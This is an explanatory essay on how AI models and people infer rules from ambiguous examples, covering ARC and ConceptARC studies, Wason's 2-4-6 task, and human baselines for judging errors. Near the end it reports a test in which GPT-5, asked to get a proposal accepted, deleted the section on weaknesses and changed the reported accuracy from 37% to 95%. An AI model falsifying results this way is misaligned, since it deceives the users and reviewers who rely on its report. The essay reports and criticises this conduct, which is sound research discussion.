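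The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave these two answers. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. A small network's preference for copying or for rules is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular large model will do.

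The way a model learns a task can also affect the order in which its behavior changes. Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through its training on general text. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training, the word "many" in the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. When they instead trained another model, Pythia-1.4B, directly on the task, its accuracy rose at the same time as this change or before it. A small network learning a single task may therefore go through different stages from a language model learning from general text.

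## Intended and unintended rules in visual puzzles

The examples in AmbiBench fit two rules by design. Most puzzle designers intend a single answer, but their examples can still fit rules they never thought of. Researchers have studied this using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

An ARC puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

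Chollet wanted the ARC puzzles to depend on knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with, such as ideas about objects, number and basic geometry. Solvers are also meant to prefer a simple combination of these ideas to a complicated one when both fit the examples. In Bayesian terms, ARC relies on a hypothesis space and a prior that people are supposed to share.

Even experts can extend a puzzle in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle with three-by-three grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's colour. Researchers on two projects wrote programs to generate more examples. One program made only three-by-three grids. The other made wider grids, divided each row into three regions and chose the colour by which region contained the one differently coloured cell. Both programs' rules fit the published examples,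 but a solver would have little reason to infer the second rule from them.

### Where ARC scores stand

The best models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. In ARC Prize's official score table, *Results*, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reached 98.5% in November 2026. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in the annual competition scored 91% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% a year earlier.

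ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments that have no stated rules or goal. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on it, but scores depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its previous reasoning.

These scores measure how often models give the intended answer, not which rules they use to reach it. The most detailed study of those rules tested models from 2025, so its accuracy figures are well below those of current models.

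### Rating the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, later revised), Beger, Yi and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. Each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks.

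The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, the models read each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each representing a colour. They had to state the rule in words and produce the output grid. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study, in which people saw the grids as pictures, drew their answers and described their rules.

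The team then rated each rule by hand as intended, unintended, or incorrect, meaning that it did not fit the examples. Four raters independently judged 192 of the rules, and pairs of raters agreed on 85% of them on average, with a kappa of 0.70.

In the text version, the rules the models stated matched their own output grids in 92% to 98% of cases, so the rules at least described the answers well. The table shows results for models that worked from text at medium reasoning effort and could run Python code.

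| Solver | Tasks answered correctly | Correct answers with an intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule | With no classifiable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, and it reached 77.1% without Python. Yet about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of this gap comes from unintended rules, since o3 and people stated incorrect rules at fairly similar rates.

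Unintended rules also accounted for 52% of o3's wrong answers, 25% of Gemini's and 21% of Claude's. In those cases, the model had found a rule that fit every example but gave a different answer from the designers' rule on the test grid. Such an answer could be seen as a mistake by the model or a flaw in the puzzle.

### Shapes in order of their colour numbers

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. One person and Claude each wrote almost exactly this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by their number of cells, break ties by the digit that stood for each shape's colour, and remove the first two. This fit the examples but gave the wrong output for the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which did not fit all the examples.

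Gemini's rule works only if the colours have an order. The text version can suggest one because it represents blue as 1 and yellow as 4, although the designers meant these digits as arbitrary labels. Colours in a picture have no such order.

An unintended rule can produce the right answer. In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by the digits that represent them and choose the second smallest. Gemini's rule was very similar, and both models got the answer right.

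Other shortcuts did not involve digits. In a puzzle showing a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom one by its density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This would have worked on all three of the puzzle's test grids, so Claude's answers could not have shown whether it was using density or the intended rule. In the text version, about 30% of the models' rules that fit the examples were unintended across all concepts, compared with 71% for overlapping shapes.

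Goodman's argument about "grue" applies here, because how simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to express it. In a grid of digits, "the larger number" is as easy to express as "the upper object", but people who see colours instead of digits can't use the larger-number rule.

### Would people take the same shortcuts?

One weakness of the comparison with people is that about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises people's share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules that could be classified were intended, but the true gap between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks.

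The original study also did not collect rules from people who answered incorrectly, so it is unknown whether their wrong answers came from unintended rules as often as o3's did.

The models' individual answers also varied between runs. When the team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, its rule received the same rating all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall shares were stable, so the study is better evidence of how often a model uses unintended rules than of how it will approach a particular puzzle. Gemini, for example, might not sort the shapes by colour number if given the same puzzle again.

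A more basic objection is that people saw pictures while the models read digits, and people given the digits might have taken the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the claim, made by others, that high scores on these same digits are evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions. The models' stated rules show that a high score isn't enough to establish that.

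This reply counts against the claim about scores, but it doesn't show that models and people have different inductive biases, because the two groups saw different versions of the examples.

o3's own results suggest that the format matters. Without Python, 34% of its rules that fit the examples were unintended when it read digits, but only 16% were when it saw pictures. When it could run Python on the pictures, the figure rose to 32%, perhaps because the code turned them back into numbers. This comparison is only suggestive, because o3 without Python found a fitting rule for fewer than half as many pictures as text grids, and those were probably the easier puzzles.

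In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Over two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. The researchers suggest the model had adapted too closely to the digits while training on ARC puzzles. Unfamiliar symbols could also be harder to read for other reasons, and the researchers did not rate the rules GPT-5.2 used with the symbols.

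Changing which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test. The digits would stay familiar, but a rule that relied on their order would often stop fitting the examples. Giving people the same grids of digits would then show how much of the remaining difference comes from the learner.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

The models did much worse with pictures. At medium effort without Python, none of them got more than 6% of the tasks right. Python helped o3 considerably, but the others only slightly. Yet all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

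| Model, with pictures and Python | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When given pictures, the models often misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colours. A model can identify the rule that the top and bottom objects disappear without locating their exact cells, but its answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Accuracy therefore underestimated how often the models had found the intended rule from pictures, and overestimated how often they had found it from text. In Firestone's terms, performance was a poor guide to competence in both cases.

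### How people solve ARC puzzles and where they go wrong

People also misread the examples, often in the same way as each other. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 40 people under supervision and another 220 online. Participants had up to three tries at each puzzle and learned after each try whether they were right. The supervised group solved 90% of the puzzles on average and the online group 80%.

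The researchers recorded every change participants made to the grid. In the online group, people took longer to start drawing on harder puzzles, and their drawings differed more from one another. As the session went on, people started sooner but became slightly less accurate, so practice did not seem to make them better at finding rules.

In one puzzle, which required completing a rotating pattern, 54 people in the online group drew the correct grid on their first attempt, while 71 drew one of three other grids. A second puzzle required recolouring small groups of connected cells. Most people who gave the common wrong answers drew them as directly as others drew the right one, and a few cleared the grid, started again and arrived at the same wrong answer. These people seem to have applied a definite rule rather than guessed.

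Ahn and colleagues did not ask participants to state their rules, so it is unclear whether the wrong rules fit all the examples. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct such rules from wrong answers alone. They used an earlier dataset of attempts by more than 1,700 people at the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and excluded answers that looked like slips of the mouse or copies of a grid on the screen.

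For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that carries out the intended rule. A language model then proposed small changes to the program, and they kept any version that reproduced a particular person's wrong answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers. On the puzzles with programs written by people, the altered programs were 19% shorter than the originals on average. When the same method had to reproduce the correct answer, the altered programs were only 5% shorter, so people's wrong rules seem to have been simpler than the intended ones.

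About 21% of the wrong answers that the method could explain matched programs that fit some but not all of the examples. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. On the puzzles with human-written programs, 41% of these partial rules fit the first example or first few examples, and 17% fit the last. People may settle on a rule early and not check it against all the examples. Puzzle designers may also tend to put simpler examples first, which would produce the same pattern.

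Only 1.7% of the explained wrong answers came from programs that fit every example. This figure is not comparable with the 52% of o3's wrong answers that came with an unintended rule, because the two concern different puzzles and the reconstruction could only replace lines of the original program, not add to it. It would therefore probably miss an elaborate rule like Gemini's. When the same method was applied to two language models, programs that fit every example also accounted for few of the explained errors, 3.0% in the least accurate setting and 6.7% for the most accurate model.

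### Do models fail on the same puzzles as people?

LeGris and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, on 400 of the puzzles. Qwen solved 81%. GPT-OSS solved 72% at high reasoning effort, 51% at medium and 25% at low. People solved about 60% on their first attempt.

The models made similar kinds of errors to people. The most common error for both was using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it was. The models' programs were also shorter than the intended ones, especially when the models reasoned less. A statistical classifier could distinguish people's errors from those of the less accurate model settings, but not reliably from those of Qwen or of GPT-OSS at high effort.

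However, people and models mostly failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34 (1 would mean the same order of difficulty). It was 0.49 to 0.82 between the models' own settings.

Chance variation explains some of this difference, because only about ten people attempted each puzzle. But the models' success rates also came from ten attempts per puzzle, and those rates still agreed with each other more closely. Some of that agreement is expected, because three of the four settings used the same model. The results suggest that a puzzle people find easy may not be easy for a model.

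### Testing a rule more than once

A single test grid often can't distinguish the intended rule from another that fits the examples. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. The program produced 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids.

Reviewers checked every puzzle and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous examples, which the researchers then corrected. The reviewers could only check whether they saw one sensible rule, so the review relied on the same shared human preferences as the puzzles.

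The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. The 93% and 23% figures would have been about the same if the model had either fully understood or completely missed each puzzle's rule. Unintended rules would produce this gap because they give the right answer for only some grids. Careless errors in drawing the output would also produce it, and the researchers did not collect the models' rules to tell the two explanations apart. They also did not test the leading commercial models, which would probably do better.

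Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could use each ARC rule in five ways besides solving the ordinary puzzle. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make a pair of their own, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output grid. They gave the right output for 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%.

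Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. The tests also count an answer as right only if it follows the designated rule, so a model could fail by consistently applying another rule that fits the examples.

More examples can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small neural network from scratch on the examples from their 1,600 puzzles. It solved 18% of the test grids when trained on three examples per puzzle and 77% when trained on 24. The share of puzzles in which it solved all ten test grids rose from 2% to 58%. The extra examples would have ruled out many unintended rules, but they also gave the network more practice, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

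## The 2-4-6 task and the habit of confirming a guess

In the experiments on ambiguous rules so far, someone else usually chose the examples. A learner that can choose its own can resolve the ambiguity by testing an example that fits some of the competing rules but not others. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people do this.

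### Wason's experiment

Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. He told them that 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, or triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. If they were wrong, he said so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

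The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 students (21%) got it right on their first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers rise by two, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 were right on their second attempt, and 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule.

Students whose first announced rule was right had tried eight triples on average before announcing it, compared with fewer than four for students whose first rule was wrong. The students who were right had also heard "no" more often, for 21% of their triples compared with 4%.

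One student tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three fit the rule, and she announced that it was adding two, because the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". Told that this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two. After Wason rejected that too, she proposed that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. This was her previous rule in different words, since both describe evenly spaced numbers. She gave up after 45 minutes.

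Wason considered whether students guessed wrong because they were used to number puzzles with a single right answer, and so never suspected that 2, 4, 6 could fit several rules. That might explain a first mistake, but it doesn't explain well why nine students announced two or more wrong rules, because they had already learned that the obvious rule could be wrong.

### Why 8, 10, 12 can't expose the mistake

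"Rising by two" is a sensible first guess, since by the size principle 2, 4, 6 would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule were "any rising numbers". But a player who tests the guess with 8, 10, 12 will get a yes under either rule, because all numbers that rise by two also rise. The answer therefore doesn't change the odds between the two rules, and neither would testing a hundred more triples that rise by two.

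To discover that the guess is wrong, the player needs to try a triple that breaks it but fits the true rule, such as 2, 4, 7. A triple that breaks both rules, such as 6, 4, 2, can't reveal the error because the answer would be "no" under either one.

Such triples are easy to find. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 form a million triples, counting repeats and different orders. Of these, 161,700 rise, but only 96 rise by two at each step. A randomly chosen triple that breaks the guess would have about a 16% chance of showing that the guess is wrong, and four of them would have a slightly better than even chance.

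### When confirming a guess is a good test

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to seek support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of this behaviour is better described as a habit of positive testing. A positive test tries a case that should fit the rule if the guess is right, and a negative test tries one that should not. People mostly use positive tests, but those tests can also prove a guess wrong. The table shows what a player who guesses "rising by two" can learn from each kind of test.

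| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that exposes it | Negative test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Too narrow | None | 2, 4, 7 (fits) |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 (doesn't fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (doesn't fit) | None |

If the rule were "consecutive even numbers", a player who used only negative tests would be as stuck as Wason's students were.

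Players don't know which of these situations they are in, but they can estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases fit the true rule, and the guess also covers 100 cases, 80 of them correctly. The guess then wrongly includes 20 cases and wrongly leaves out 20. A random positive test has a 20% chance of exposing a mistake (20 of 100 cases), compared with about 2% for a random negative test (20 of 900).

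If a share t of all cases fits the rule and the guess covers about the same share, a positive test is (1 − t)/t times as likely as a negative test to expose a mistake. A positive test is therefore the better choice whenever fewer than half of all cases fit the rule. Klayman and Ha think this situation is common outside the laboratory, since people mostly investigate unusual things, such as what puts someone at risk of a rare disease.

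Positive testing fails when the guess is much narrower than the true rule. In the 2-4-6 task, the true rule, rising numbers, covers only about a sixth of all triples, which would otherwise favour positive tests, but the guess "rising by two" covers about one triple in 10,000. Positive testing is also risky when missing a case could do serious harm. Doctors have to examine some people who tested negative to find out whether a test misses a dangerous infection.

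People can solve Wason's task without giving up the habit of confirming a guess. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who called rising triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of saying yes or no. Participants used even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of each. A triple chosen to fit a guess about MED can turn out to be DAX, which shows that the guess is wrong. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* likewise notes that people don't strictly need to try to disprove their guess to solve the task.

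### Language models and number triples

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for eleven language models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without reasoning. Each game began with a triple that fits at least four rules. For example, the numbers in −77, 75, −47 are all odd, the middle one is the largest, their signs are mixed and at least one is a multiple of 3. Each of these four rules was the hidden rule in a separate game.

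For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple. It received feedback on whether each triple fit the rule but not on whether its guesses were right, and it succeeded if any guess matched the rule. This standard is more lenient than scoring Wason's students on their first announcement, because a model could guess the right rule, abandon it, and still succeed. The success rates therefore can't be compared with the students' 21%.

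To measure confirmation bias, Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tested triples that did not fit the model's latest guess by the number that did. Another language model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the triple fit. Qwen3-32B with reasoning had the lowest ratio, 0.14, which means about one in eight of its triples did not fit its guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66, or about two in five, and found the most rules (73%).

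Models with higher ratios generally found more rules, but other abilities mattered too. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The researchers then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One asked for both a DAX rule and a MED rule. The other told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The table shows the average share of rules found.

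| Instructions | Six models with reasoning | Five models without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| DAX and MED | 57% | 13% |
| Opposites | 55% | 25% |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarize the result as a rise from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two instructions for the models with reasoning. Those models also ran more negative tests. Models without reasoning succeeded slightly less often with the DAX and MED version. The opposites prompt also nearly gives away the strategy, because it ends with advice to test triples that contradict the model's idea as well as ones that confirm it.

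Training could replace the instructions. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, went from 21% to 59% after learning to imitate the tests that the larger Qwen3-32B chose under the opposites instructions. After similar training on its own tests, Qwen3-32B also improved from 57% to 77% on a different puzzle, which involves working out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-8B's gains on that puzzle could have been due to chance.

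No people played this version of the game. The human results come from Wason, whose ratio measured something different and can't be compared with a model's 0.66. He compared each student's stated reasons with all the triples that followed, so a student who dropped one idea and then ran only positive tests of the next would still have raised the ratio. Students who were right the first time averaged 1.79, and those who were wrong averaged 0.24.

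A low ratio was not always a fault in these games either. One starting triple was 79, 43, 31, and two of its possible rules were "contains a prime" and "all prime numbers". A model that guessed the first when the second was true could find its mistake only with a positive test, such as 7, 8, 10.

### Hidden categories instead of numbers

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, point out that earlier tests of language models did not track whether a guess was too narrow or too broad. They designed 100 games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow, as in Wason's task. The player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and guess that the rule is "vertebrates" when it is "animals". To discover the mistake, the player has to test something outside its guess, such as three insects.

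Twelve models played, with up to 20 turns per game. A second copy of the same model answered whether each set of three items fit the rule and, as in Wason's study, whether an announced rule was right. Its occasional mistakes had no detectable effect on success.

Models post-trained to reason generally found more of the rules. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, while the best model without this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than all the models without this training. Today's leading models are newer than these and may well find more.

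Models that ran a larger share of negative tests tended to succeed more often. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. The link also appeared in an analysis of individual games that controlled for differences between models, so it probably doesn't arise only because stronger models do everything better.

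The result depends on the design. Nearly all the models had a guess that was too narrow on more than half of the turns, and only a negative test can show that such a guess is wrong. If the guesses had usually been too broad, the same preference for negative tests would probably have hurt the models' performance.

In games they lost, models often guessed rules about spelling, such as that all the items start with "a" or have exactly three vowels, much like the letter-h rule for the hiker sentence. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost. But lost games tend to last longer, which leaves more time for odd guesses, and a player may turn to spelling only after running out of better ideas.

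Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test people on these games, so it is unknown whether people would find more of the rules, or whether they would also resort to spelling when stuck.

### A shared mistake is still a mistake

Like Wason's students, the models without reasoning mostly tried cases that fit their guess. The two examples in AmbiBench were not enough to determine the rule, but in the 2-4-6 task the player can learn more by asking whether other triples fit. The students' first guess was reasonable, but they were wrong to announce it with confidence after a few tests that would have given the same results whether the guess was right or too narrow.

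Of the 28 students who announced a rule, 22 were wrong the first time. A model that behaved like most of them would score well on error agreement but still have the wrong rule. The habit of confirming a guess can also do harm outside the laboratory. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a hiring manager who believes that one group of people performs better, keeps hiring from it and takes each success as confirmation. The manager never learns how people from other groups would have performed, and neither would an AI system that chose applicants the same way.

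### Stating a rule and acting on it

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same tasks, using a text adventure called Hero's Journey. The player reads accounts of earlier quests and has to work out, for example, which weapon defeats a new guardian. In one task, a guardian's class and role each add to the size of weapon needed. If being a ranger adds 2 and being a berserker adds 1, a guardian who is both requires a weapon of size 3. The accounts contain enough information to identify the intended rule, unlike the sequence 2, 4, 6.

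There are eight tasks, four about choosing an item and four about adding the right steps to the quest. One score measures how well the player states the rule. The other measures how efficiently the player acts, by multiplying the success rate by

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts needed to try every option and t is the number the player used. With five weapon sizes, a player who succeeds at the first attempt scores 1, one who succeeds at the third scores 0.17, and one who needs all five scores 0.

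People averaged 0.64 for acting and 0.71 for stating the rule. The strongest of six models, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.51 and 0.41. The two scores were also more closely correlated in people, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.54 for models. People who missed the rule generally acted inefficiently, but models sometimes acted fairly well without being able to state it. In a task where one role overrides the usual choice of weapon, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for acting and 0 for stating the rule. Conversely, in a task about which extra step to take and when, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for stating the rule and only 0.03 for acting on it.

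The human figures come from seven people, who tried one version of each task, while each model's scores are averages over 20 versions. Zheng and colleagues call the human baseline indicative rather than definitive. They also limited the models' replies to 512 tokens, which may have left little room for reasoning.

A model can act well without knowing the rule by copying a weapon from the earlier quests, which often include the right one. In one task, the models' efficiency followed the success rate expected from such copying more closely than it followed how much of the rule the accounts revealed.

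Copying can't explain every success. In another task, class determines the weapon's size and role determines its colour, and the right combination never appears in the accounts. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93 for acting on this task and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.91, while people scored 0.75. Copying is also impossible in the matching task about steps, where no model scored above 0.12 and people scored 0.57.

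## When an unintended choice counts as a failure

Wason's students could have tested more triples, but a model that has to answer after two examples in a prompt may have no chance to test its guess. If it then follows a rule that the prompt's writer did not intend, either the model or the examples could be at fault. Giving people the same examples seems to be a way to tell which.

### The argument for a human baseline

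The argument has two premises:

1. A learner fails only if the examples, together with background knowledge that it shares with the designer, made the intended rule available.
2. What people infer from the same material shows what was available.

An unintended choice counts as a failure of the model if few people would make the same choice, and as a flaw in the examples if most people would.

The first premise explains why it would be harsh to fault Reiter for guessing 32 in the circle sequence, since nothing in the numbers suggested circles. It also allows for background knowledge, which can matter more than the examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night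 (1 or 0), and searches for weights that reproduce Alice's choices.

Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit both of her past choices just as well, although they describe someone who likes high prices and night flights. The table shows one of those past choices, followed by an invented new one.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
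|---|---|---|
| Past choice: night, no stops, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: night, one stop, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: day, one stop, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: day, no stops, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New choice: night, no stops, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights favour the flight Alice took, which was the only one without a stop. In the new choice, Alice would want the cheap daytime flight, but an assistant with the other weights would book the expensive night flight. Few people would make that mistake, because they know travellers generally prefer to pay less. By the human baseline, the mistake therefore counts as the assistant's failure. But this assistant is a simple search program with no information about travellers, so it lacks the shared background that the first premise requires. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about travel, so the premise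 fits it better.

### Problems with the premises

The first premise covers which rule a learner chooses, but not how confident the learner is. When two examples support two rules equally, a learner can choose the unintended one without making a reasoning error, but it would be an error to be 99% certain of that choice.

The second premise is more reliable when most people find the intended rule than when most people miss it. If most people find it, the material must have made it available, at least to them, but if most miss it, they may have overlooked something, so the examples aren't necessarily at fault. In AmbiBench's longer test, Tamkin and colleagues found that people still made mistakes even though the labels usually singled out one feature within a few sentences.

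People and the model also need to have the same material, which they did not in the ConceptARC comparison of coloured grids with digits.

A model that agrees with people on every test item may still have learned a rule that no person would. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in exams. A few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model that misunderstands the concept differently could still pass the exam.

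Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on seven models from 2024 and 2025. The models correctly defined concepts such as rhyme schemes 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. Newer models may do better, but the point about exams does not depend on the exact figure.

### Errors, harm and disagreement

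People can share a real mistake, as most of Wason's students did. The human baseline should therefore apply only when careful reasoning leaves more than one possible rule and the learner cannot find out more. This means researchers have to establish which rules the examples support before asking how people interpret them.

The harm a choice causes also does not depend on how many people would have made it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes tests of AI agents that operate computers. In one, GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user did not know well, and it left the access setting at the default, which was full access. Many people might have done the same, but the notes would have been just as exposed. In another, GPT-5 had the vague task of making sure a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

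The best reply is that the human baseline helps identify the cause of a misreading but doesn't measure the damage. If most people would have left the notes at full access, clearer instructions or a safer default would help people as well as models. If hardly anyone would have invented results, the model needs fixing, because users shouldn't have to ask for honesty. Severe harm is still a reason to prevent a mistake, even one that most people would make.

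People also disagree with each other, so the verdict depends on whom the researcher asks. A nurse reads "pt" in a note as "patient", while an office manager may read it as "part-time". The natural comparison group is the writer's usual readers. The order of the trials can also change how they read an example, so the people and the model have to be tested under the same conditions. If readers then split 60 to 40, it is sensible to conclude that the examples were ambiguous and neither choice was a failure. A small group often can't show whether readers are split like this. If 10 out of 16 people choose a rule, the true share could plausibly be from 39% to 82%.

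A rule that people would be less likely to infer is sometimes the better one. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes human and machine learners as complementary. People are good at generalizing from a few examples using common sense, while statistical systems are good at finding patterns in large, complex datasets. A system that predicted which molecules kill bacteria from a feature no chemist had considered would be valuable because it departed from the rule people would infer.

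In such a case, nobody chose the examples to convey a rule, so there is no message to misread. The rule is good if it works on new data. An unusual rule can also be a bad shortcut. Shah and colleagues mention a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Few doctors would use that rule, and it would stop working on photographs without rulers. If people would not choose a rule, that is a good reason to test it on new cases, but it does not show whether the rule is an insight or a shortcut.

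### Four standards, one case

The human baseline is one of several standards for judging a choice, and an example from AmbiBench shows how these standards can conflict. After two labelled sentences, the learner has to label "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house", which is X if negation matters and Y if proper nouns do. People's results on the negation task suggest that most would answer X, even if the designer intended the rule to be about proper nouns.

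An ideal Bayesian learner that considered the two features equally plausible would give each answer a probability of 50%. It could choose either, but it should not be confident in its choice. The answer had no further consequences in the experiment, so neither choice did any harm. The table shows how four possible responses rate under each standard.

| Standard | X, evenly split | X, nearly certain | Y, evenly split | Y, nearly certain |
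|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Failure | Failure | Success | Success |
| Majority human reading | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Ideal Bayesian learner | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Consequences | No failure | No failure | No failure | No failure |

Each standard suits a different purpose. The designer's intention matters most to someone who needs the job done. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents with incomplete instructions, checks their work against the full task, including requirements the agents never saw. This measures how much the missing information lowers performance, but a low score does not show that an agent misread the instructions it was given. The majority reading is a better test of whether a model understands examples as other readers would.

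The ideal learner's judgment depends on its prior. In AmbiBench, it should give the two features even odds because the researchers picked the intended one at random. Outside the experiment, people who write examples like these may mean negation more often than proper nouns. If so, a learner whose prior reflected this would lean towards X, bringing its judgment closer to the majority's.

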